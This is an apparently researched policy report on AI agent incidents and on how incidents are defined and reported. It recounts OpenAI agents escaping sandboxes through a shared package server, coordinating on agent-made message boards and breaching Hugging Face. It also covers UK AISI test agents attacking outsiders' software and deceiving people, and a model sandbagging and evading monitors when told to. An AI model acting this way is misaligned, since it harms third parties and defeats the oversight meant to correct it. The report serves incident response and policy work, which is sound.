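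UK AISI had assumed that the agents would treat the simulated networks as the limit of the exercise. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but did not explain how they could use the internet. The institute had provided internet access so that the agents could download tools. It had seen no need to forbid them from deceiving outsiders, because the developers had trained the models to behave well. It was therefore relying on that training in a test for which it had deliberately switched off some of the developers' other protections.

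In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended limits. That mistake cannot be the full explanation, because AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to succeed legitimately. The open-source maintainers had no part in these assumptions because they didn't know a test was under way.

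Private testing also went wrong. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that on August 4, the day UK AISI disclosed its incident, OpenAI said Irregular had uncovered another case. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* says both disclosures involved models exploiting parts of the open internet.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during its cyber evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left an unnamed third party's testing environment connected to the internet. UK AISI, by contrast, knew its agents were online but misjudged what they would do.

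UK AISI promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and now requires staff to justify giving an agent internet access. It ran the Zero Energy test without internet access. That protects outsiders but makes the test less like a real attack, because a criminal using the model would have online tools and information.

### What a model does when nobody has asked

UK AISI also built a propensity test around incidents like these. It gives the model a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts have failed and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. The model cannot reach any real system, because other language models simulate everything it sees. The evaluators look for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

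UK AISI tested Astra before its release, with the model's cyber classifiers off. Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for one. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, Help Net Security reports.

These percentages describe behaviour in one unusual situation without the normal protections. To estimate how often a deployed model would do damage, we need several more quantities. A simple version of the calculation is:

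$$\text{damaging attacks per month} = N \times s \times a \times m \times d$$

*N* is the number of tasks people give the agent each month, *s* is the share of those tasks that resemble the test, and *a* is the share of these test-like tasks in which the agent attacks. The safeguards miss a share *m* of the attacks, and a share *d* of the missed attacks do damage, for example because a maintainer accepts the malicious code.

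UK AISI's test estimates only *a*. Suppose, with invented numbers for the rest, that the agent receives a million tasks a month and one in 10,000 resembles the test. There would then be 100 relevant tasks and about 29 attacks a month. If the safeguards miss 5% of these attacks and one in ten missed attacks does damage, the result is about 0.15 damaging attacks a month, or one every seven months. If the safeguards miss 50%, the result is about 1.5 a month. A tenfold disagreement about the safeguards changes the answer as much as a tenfold disagreement about the model. Estimating the total risk would also require judging how much harm each attack does.

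Even *a* depends heavily on the details of the test. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, OpenAI reports. When UK AISI explicitly excluded the internet, the number fell to 2 of 500. One clarification therefore cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%, a thirtyfold difference. (The 12% in OpenAI's document and the 29.2% published later both come from UK AISI's supply-chain testing of Astra. Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains the difference, so anyone using one of the figures should say which.)

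How the evaluators handled requests for permission also affected the result. Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A person might have refused the same request, but many companies want agents so that nobody has to answer their questions.

A harder problem is that Astra often suggested in its written reasoning that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before acting against them, so an agent that attacks only what it believes is fake could still harm real targets.

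OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. In one test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools, and used a monitor to flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval or disabling monitoring. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In another, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks and access to a shortcut they were forbidden to use. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

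A model could well be more careful than its predecessor with ordinary coding but less careful when stuck on a hacking task. The shortcut test fits that explanation less well, because it also involved hacking tasks on which the models were stuck. However, its forbidden target was part of the test's own infrastructure, whereas UK AISI's evaluation offered a route through outsiders' software. That difference may explain the discrepancy, but these results alone are not enough to tell. OpenAI's summary that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol fairly describes most of its tests, but a security agency concerned with supply-chain attacks would have good reason to give more weight to the exception.

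### Rare failures in large numbers

The scale of deployment matters even when the failure rate is tiny. Suppose an agent causes a serious failure in 0.1% of runs. The chance that a single run goes well is 0.999, so if the runs are independent, the chance that all of 1,000 runs go well is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

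If an agent fails in 0.1% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is under 10% in 100 runs, about 63% in 1,000 and over 99% in 5,000. That failure rate may be acceptable to a customer who runs the agent a few times a week but far too high for an agency responsible for a whole country's hospitals.

In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra had 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, a rate of 0.063%. At that rate, the chance of at least one flag in 1,000 similar tasks would be about 47%. A flag is not the same as damage, and OpenAI cautions that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside customers.

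The calculation assumes that runs fail independently, which may not hold. The only risk might instead be a faulty update with a 0.1% chance of making all 1,000 runs fail together. Each run would still have a 0.1% chance of failing, and the average number of failures would still be one, but the chance of any failure would fall from 63% to 0.1%. An operator with a few spare staff could cope with occasional single failures but not with 1,000 at once.

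In July, UK AISI saw one agent leave public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had created. Agents in later runs found and used them, so it would be a mistake to treat the 122 runs as independent draws from the same distribution.

If an evaluator sees no failures in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. So 500 clean runs cannot exclude a rate of 0.6%, and it takes about 3,000 to show that the rate is below 0.1%. At the same confidence level, Astra's 2 failures in 500 runs fit a true rate anywhere from roughly 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 70.

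More test runs do not help if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 baseline runs. But in Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples. OpenAI reports that Apollo also had only three days for the work and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

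### Watching a system in use

Monitoring avoids some of these problems because it covers real tasks and real users, but it has difficulties of its own. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the American testing centre's report NIST AI 800-4, surveys these difficulties. It draws on a literature review and three workshops from April and May 2025, which included people from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. The review grew from 23 papers to 87 as the team followed citations and suggestions.

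Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team classified extracts from the papers the same way. They identified six things people monitor: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society more widely. This method is good at finding problems that practitioners recognise, but it cannot measure how common or serious those problems are.

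One main finding is that practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, what counted as normal performance, or what to do about an anomaly. For example, a hospital might record that its AI assistant has started giving different answers but have no agreed threshold for switching it off.

A developer may not know how people use its model unless the business that deployed it monitors that use and passes on what it learns. That business can see little of the model's inner workings. Privacy law and promises to customers may prevent either from sharing activity logs. One participant said it was "unclear still" where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

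Money and incentives make this worse. Rao and colleagues report complaints about the cost of monitoring long agent tasks, the shortage of qualified staff and competitive pressure to release products quickly. Companies also have little reason to publish information that could expose them to legal claims. Better monitoring software would not solve this kind of problem.

Deception is the only barrier the team lists as specific to security monitoring. A system might behave well when watched and differently when detection seems unlikely. OpenAI's findings on Astra make this a practical concern. The company monitors all of Astra's tool use, partly by reading the model's written reasoning, but found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without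 being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding secret messages in its reasoning.

This affects the coding simulation too. OpenAI judged misbehaviour there from the model's reasoning, so flags may have fallen from 73 to 34 partly because the monitor could no longer detect some misbehaviour. That probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because Astra also did better in tests that counted actions. In realistic office tasks, its rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes was 3.4%, compared with 18.8% for Sol, when neither had instructions about asking for confirmation.

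### Making the case for release

A safety case sets out the reasoning that leads from test results to a decision. UK AISI defines it as an argument about a particular context of training or deployment. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. In November 2024, AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about cyber attacks. A result like Zero Energy makes that argument very hard to defend for the newest models, so the developer has to rely on safeguards and on the model's behaviour instead.

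OpenAI's explanation for releasing Astra does not follow that template, but its reasoning about misbehaviour can be put in a similar form:

1. Astra respects security and safety limits more reliably than Sol.
2. Safeguards and monitoring will stop some of the misbehaviour that remains.
3. Sol was acceptable to release.
4. Therefore Astra is acceptable to release.

The third premise is implicit, and OpenAI relies mostly on the first. It acknowledges that its monitoring has become less reliable and says there is no substitute for a model that behaves well. UK AISI's supply-chain result is a direct exception to the first premise, though only in one simulated setting and with the classifiers off.

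Even if all three premises are true, the comparison with Sol does not account for how severe each failure is. A more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves, so halving the number of failures would not reduce the risk if the average failure became three times as bad. OpenAI partly addresses this by giving Astra stronger cyber protections than earlier models had. The argument then depends on how well those protections work against both outside attackers and the model itself, which UK AISI's test could not measure because the cyber classifiers were off.

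A safety case also needs revision when the model's use changes. On September 29, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Evidence from single coding tasks would not by itself justify running an agent that keeps working while its user is asleep.

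## What counts as an incident

Calling an event an "incident" can start a legal deadline, bring in outside investigators or oblige a company to stop a test. The definitions in use in 2026 differ on whether the AI system must be the target or can be the cause, and on how much harm is required. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack is useful for comparing the definitions because it clearly meets some and falls short of others.

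### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research prototype it did not plan to release. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. It ran the models in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet, but let them fetch software packages through a shared internal server.

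In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI traces the trouble on that server to May 8, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get out through the package server and failed. Four days later another agent, which needed a different file, left a note on the server asking any other agent to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By May 26 agents were getting onto the internet, partly with information from the board, and around then a team inside OpenAI saw some of this activity.

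On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. After finding that agents had taken administrator control of it, staff took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or did not act on.

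The next day agents found another flaw in the same software, got back onto the internet and built a new message board out of folder names. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. They broke in using login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally published, along with flaws in the company's own systems. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets there, and copied four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected to hacking tests.

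KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down without help, and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. On July 19 another alarm at OpenAI showed agents attacking its internal systems, but nobody there connected this to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with a third company, and asked Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face had already changed two of them while dealing with the break-in, and its investigation had turned up OpenAI's server name. Willison's favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for a precaution that Hugging Face had already taken.

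OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the prototype.

OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, so the history of missed warnings in May and June rests on the company's account. About 1,200 agents joined the message board, and some 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Mission Local.

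The investigators disagreed somewhat about the agents' purpose. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, whereas Hugging Face's team thought they were trying to get benchmark materials such as reference solutions. In an earlier Fortune article (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

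### The American definitions

US law already defines an incident in ordinary cybersecurity as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system. For example, someone might read or change information they shouldn't, or stop a system from working. An event that violates the law or security policies also counts.

CISA's playbook for AI incidents, which grew out of its exercises with AI companies, borrows the first half of that definition but changes what the event must threaten. In the wording quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the threat must be to the AI system itself, another system that it has "enabled and/or created", or the information that these systems hold. For the first of its exercises, CISA had also required that the event disrupt the system's behaviour and require intervention,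 SecurityWeek reports, but the quoted wording has no such condition. The theft of a model's weights might not have met that condition if the model kept running normally.

This definition covers an AI system that somebody attacks. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, points out that AI can play other parts, for example by helping a criminal write more convincing phishing emails. At the same NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories to deal with this:

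- In an AI cybersecurity incident, an adversary compromises the security of an AI system. Their examples include prompt injection, theft of a model and tampering with training data.
- In an AI-induced incident, "the development, use, or malfunction of an AI system caused harm". Their examples run from help with a bioweapon to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the task was meant to measure.

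They add that the second category might cover only harm to national security and public safety. Without some limit, it would include every wrong answer that cost somebody money.

The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA introduced a narrower term, the "SI control incident". According to the National Law Review, this is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" the operator set up to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The definition does not require harm to outsiders. The agencies' examples include an unauthorised payment and an unauthorised message to an outsider. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

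Applied to OpenAI's timeline, these terms move the start of the story. The failed escape of May 8 looks like a near miss, and the internet access of May 26 like a full control incident, more than six weeks before anyone ran code at Hugging Face. They might also have helped the staff who answered the June alarm. Those staff had found hacking activity in a hacking test, which sounds normal. The October definition directs attention to whether the agents had gone beyond the task, and they had. (The definition would not have carried the answer to the leaders who needed it.)

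### The statutory definitions

The laws set higher thresholds. California's SB 53, the law under which developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, applies to "frontier models", whose training takes more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Somebody accesses, changes or steals the model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
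2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". It must do so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarised catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute is slightly broader because it counts serious injuries towards the 50, but it also requires a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight. Under the first item in the statute's definition of a critical safety incident, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only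 if someone gets hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) names New York among the states whose frameworks SB 53 inspired, and the final version of the act closely follows California's definition. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 was quite different, and would have covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have met that test.

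Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report such incidents.

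| Definition | What must happen | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US cybersecurity incident | Unlawful danger to information or a computer system, or a breach of law or policy | Yes |
| CISA playbook | Unlawful danger to an AI system, or to systems it enables or creates | Arguably at OpenAI, doubtful at Hugging Face |
| NIST's AI-induced incident | An AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm | Yes, unless limited to national security and public safety |
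| SI control incident | An agent's significant uninstructed actions break the operator's limits | Yes |
| SI control near miss | A foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident | No, but the failed escape of May 8 fits |
| SB 53, California | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | No, according to state officials |
| RAISE Act, New York | Close to California's list | Not yet in force; probably the same answer |
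| EU AI Act | One of four serious results | Disputed, but OpenAI notified the Commission |

A security team that used only the CISA playbook's definition could record the damage OpenAI's agents did at OpenAI but leave out their larger intrusion at Hugging Face. At OpenAI, the agents compromised machines on which the company trains and tests AI, and Raunak and Cihon's list of examples includes attacks on such infrastructure. Hugging Face's dataset servers count only if they are part of an AI system or something an AI system enables.

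### Why California and Brussels got different answers

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the first and third items on SB 53's list, and the damage was far smaller than the second requires.

It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials and substituted their own software under a trusted name. The test called for hacking assigned targets, not for subverting OpenAI's controls. A lawyer could argue that this was deception against the developer, and that the agents' ability to break into a company in half a day showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Another could counter that the agents deceived a server, not OpenAI's staff, and that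 the attack fell far short of a billion dollars in damage. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its full technical report, so the state did not yet have the most detailed public account of the agents' actions.

On July 23 a European Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission, Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports. A week later, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*, an EU official said that OpenAI had told the Commission before telling the public, and that Anthropic had done the same after its own agents' break-ins.

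Part of the difference is in the law. The European list includes outcomes without injury, such as a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, which might cover personal data. The AI Act's code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, also calls for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyber attacks. Timing may also have mattered, because the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2.

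But a notification does not prove that the event met the legal definition, because a company can notify an official just to avoid a dispute later. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. Much could depend on which models take part, since the act largely exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but the prototype that carried out most of the attack was not. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger case that it did not have to report the attack. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating both companies and that lawyers dispute the act's scope.

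Two later cases suggest that OpenAI was not applying an obvious threshold for reporting incidents. Between May and July, thousands of its agents used a German wiki for programmers as a noticeboard, and four researchers attributed 14,666 edits to them. OpenAI sent Brussels an incident report about this, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). OpenAI sent no formal report about an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

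OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That description covers the break-in at Hugging Face but not the takeover of OpenAI's own server a week earlier, which harmed no third party. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of developers' internal systems.

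The attack fell below the threshold in SB 53, but California is pursuing it under other laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for public nuisance and unfair competition. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested these claims, and the incidents in the larger count were not necessarily all successful attacks. Without a common definition, it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from concealment and how much from different ways of counting. Parnes reports a similar gap for four developers combined, with roughly 30 disclosed cases and more than 80 by his own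 tally.

### An agent misled by someone else's text

The October definition depends heavily on the word "uninstructed". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it, so the agencies treat actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed.

Suppose a software company has an agent that fixes bugs. The agent is allowed to read the web but not to send company files anywhere. A thief hides an instruction on a help page to upload a file of passwords, and the agent follows it. This is an AI cybersecurity incident in the May scheme. It is not a control incident, even though the agent broke its operator's limits, because the thief directed the agent.

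The classification may change if there is no thief and the page is an honest guide to reporting bugs. The guide tells readers to attach their configuration file, and the agent uploads the company's file, which happens to contain passwords. Neither the operator nor an adversary directed the upload, so it is uninstructed and may well be a control incident, even though the agent's mistake and the company's loss are the same as in the case with the thief. Under the October definition, investigators don't have to decide what the agent "wanted", but they still have to work out what the web page's author intended.

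Many real events will fit more than one category. For example, the thief's text might ask only for the password file, but the agent uploads the file and then uses one of the passwords to open a customer database. The agent was following the thief's instructions when it uploaded the file, but not when it opened the database. A form that allows only one category would leave out one of these actions.

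Messages between agents make the definition even harder to apply. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted on notes that other agents had left. It seems better to treat the whole group as the actor, since the definition refers to "one or more" agents, and nobody had instructed the group to attack Hugging Face. If the writer of a note counted as an adversarial source instead, the agents that followed it would have been acting on instructions, and much of the attack would fall outside the definition, which can't be what the agencies meant. Treating the group as the actor works less well when the agents belong to different organisations. For example, the agent that left public offers of cooperation during UK AISI's tests might have recruited another company's agent.

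There are still good reasons for the exclusion. After a prompt injection, responders need to find the hostile text and warn others who may read it. After an uninstructed action, the fault is probably in the model or its training, and the October practices call for pausing similar agents and checking whether they have failed in the same way. Combined figures would also mislead, because a rise in criminal attacks would make it look as if models were becoming less obedient.

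In the first hours, though, nobody may yet know whether there was an injection. The exclusion does little harm if investigators apply it after collecting the evidence, but it could do a lot of harm if staff decide early that an event is "only" an injection and don't preserve the model's records.

### A document for developers

Parnes objects to this exclusion, and more broadly to the document's point of view. He notes that the October practices address organisations that train or evaluate agents, and that none of the outside organisations on his list of victims was training or evaluating agents when one reached it. He also complains that the document's monitoring list covers the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but omits accounts and access tokens. An agent acts through these, and the organisation whose systems it enters usually holds the logs.

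The Hugging Face case supports his point about the value of victims' evidence. OpenAI's server name appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, which helped the two companies confirm that they were looking at the same event. The document does tell developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But it gives victims themselves little advice.

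There is a practical case for the narrow scope, because much of the document consists of steps that only the operator can take. Hugging Face could not have paused OpenAI's agents or preserved the prototype's weights. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA said the guidance was particularly for unreleased, cutting-edge agents "with reduced safeguards". Agents of that kind caused the July attack. For Hugging Face, the attack was an intrusion. NIST already publishes general guidance on intrusions, and Hugging Face stopped this one days before OpenAI understood it. Parnes himself praises the document as the first joint government attempt to address a new kind of failure.

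This defence weakens as agents spread. A hospital that buys an agent is also an operator, and the definition of a control incident would cover its agent. But the hospital would find the practices hard to follow, because the vendor keeps the weights and many of the records.

### Plans for separate guidance

In November 2026 NIST published Internal Report 8621, on a workshop it held in May. Participants from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society doubted that ordinary incident procedures would work unchanged. ExecutiveGov reports that normal monitoring of networks and user accounts may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Cutting one machine off the network may not contain an agent that also has access to several online services.

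Participants also discussed how hard it is to reproduce an AI incident, because a model may respond differently under similar conditions. Suppose an agent breaks its limits in 2% of runs from the same starting point. An investigator who repeats the run 20 times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing the failure ($1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$), and would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance. Twenty runs without a failure are therefore poor evidence that the original report was wrong. If other agents' notes influenced the original run, the investigator would have to restore those too.

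The October practices suggest replaying the recorded actions against the repaired controls. This avoids part of the problem because a recording does the same thing every time. But if the controls block the replay, that shows only that they would stop that particular sequence, and the next agent may try another. OpenAI blocked the known routes through its package server on July 5 and 6, and agents found a new one by July 8.

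Investigators need good records for all of this, but workshop participants noted that the prompts, outputs and tool logs that explain an incident may also contain sensitive information, according to MeriTalk. Participants called for common report formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents.

NIST plans to update its main incident guide, SP 800-61. It is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. Raunak and Cihon proposed the same division in May. A separate document would cover highly capable agents that go beyond their tasks during training and testing. NIST's road map sets no deadlines.

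The two-part plan suits events with one victim and one kind of cause. If agents attacked another company like Hugging Face, that company's staff would probably turn first to the cybersecurity guidance, while the developer's staff would need Part B and the separate document on agents. Both companies could follow their instructions correctly and still produce records that are hard to match.

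## Reporting to government and warning those affected

A company that learns one of its agents has done damage may need to both report it to an authority and warn the people whose systems the agent entered. The report helps officials oversee the industry and look for patterns, while the warning lets the people affected protect themselves. The new AI laws deal almost entirely with reports to authorities.

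The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, distinguished incident reporting from incident response at NIST's workshop in May 2026. Its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), define incident reporting as formally notifying a designated government body that a qualifying incident has occurred. The notice typically goes one way, from industry to the authority, within a fixed time. Incident response means containing the damage, which requires the company and the affected parties to keep talking to each other.

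In the earlier hospital example, the developer might report to California and the hospital to CISA. Both could report on time without anyone telling the hospital that an AI agent was behind the break-in.

### Who must report, to whom and by when

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline for the first report | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Yes, since January 2026 |
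| RAISE Act, New York | Large frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed the code, to the same bodies | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, but signing is voluntary |
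| CIRCIA, US federal law on cyber incidents | Operators of critical infrastructure that suffer an attack, to CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Not as of September, when the final rule was still pending |

The fixed deadlines start when the reporting organisation learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened, so a developer that never notices what its agent did has no deadline to meet.

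The European code is the only one of these rules that sets out a full series of reports. After its first report, a developer updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first report can therefore be short and leave questions unanswered.

CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, requires the victim to report an incident, whereas the AI laws require the developer to report it. Victim reporting suits ordinary hacking, because the attacker won't report the attack. It works less well when the attacker is an AI company's agent, since the company often has a complete record of the attack and the victim may not know it happened.

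The authorities that receive reports have fewer duties than the companies that send them. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must provide a channel for reports from developers and the public, and must review those that developers send. It may pass reports to other state agencies or the federal government, but it doesn't have to warn anybody. Starting in 2027, it will publish an anonymised summary each year.

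CIRCIA would give CISA more duties, which an opinion piece in SC Media lists as making reports available to the appropriate federal bodies, identifying signs of an attack that others can look for, and distributing defensive measures. This is useful because one company may see odd logins while another finds malware, and only someone with both reports can tell that the same campaign is responsible. The piece argues that a company should have to report only once, with CISA forwarding the information to other agencies.

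These laws all leave out many users of AI. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York's approach for covering only the largest models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads itself from device to device) that changed its strategy as it spread. A person who ran such a worm would have no duty to report it under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and the developer of an open model might never learn about it. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting independent of the developers.

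California may soon tighten its own rules. On November 18, a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring companies to report more types of incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Legislators could not introduce new bills before December 7.

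### What the federal guidance adds

The last three of the ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover communication, and they go further than the statutes. Under Practice 8, a developer should tell affected parties about a compromise and share the lessons with other companies involved, such as those that supplied the test or the computers.

Under Practice 9, a company should first meet its legal duties, including any reports to CISA and law enforcement, and then volunteer information about control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. National Law Review notes that these voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which systems it compromised. If an agent used a stolen password, for example, an ordinary cyber report might record only that, but CAISSI would also want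 to know what the agent had been asked to do, such as fill in a spreadsheet.

Under Practice 10, companies should share information publicly when and where the rules require it. The practice also recommends an independent forensic audit. National Law Review's account mentions no fixed deadline for any of the three practices.

Although the practices are voluntary, the law firm that wrote the account expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. It also advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct their investigations, so that legal privilege protects the findings. This is sensible for a company facing a lawsuit, but a company that keeps its findings privileged will probably share less with CAISSI.

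### The Medicare portal

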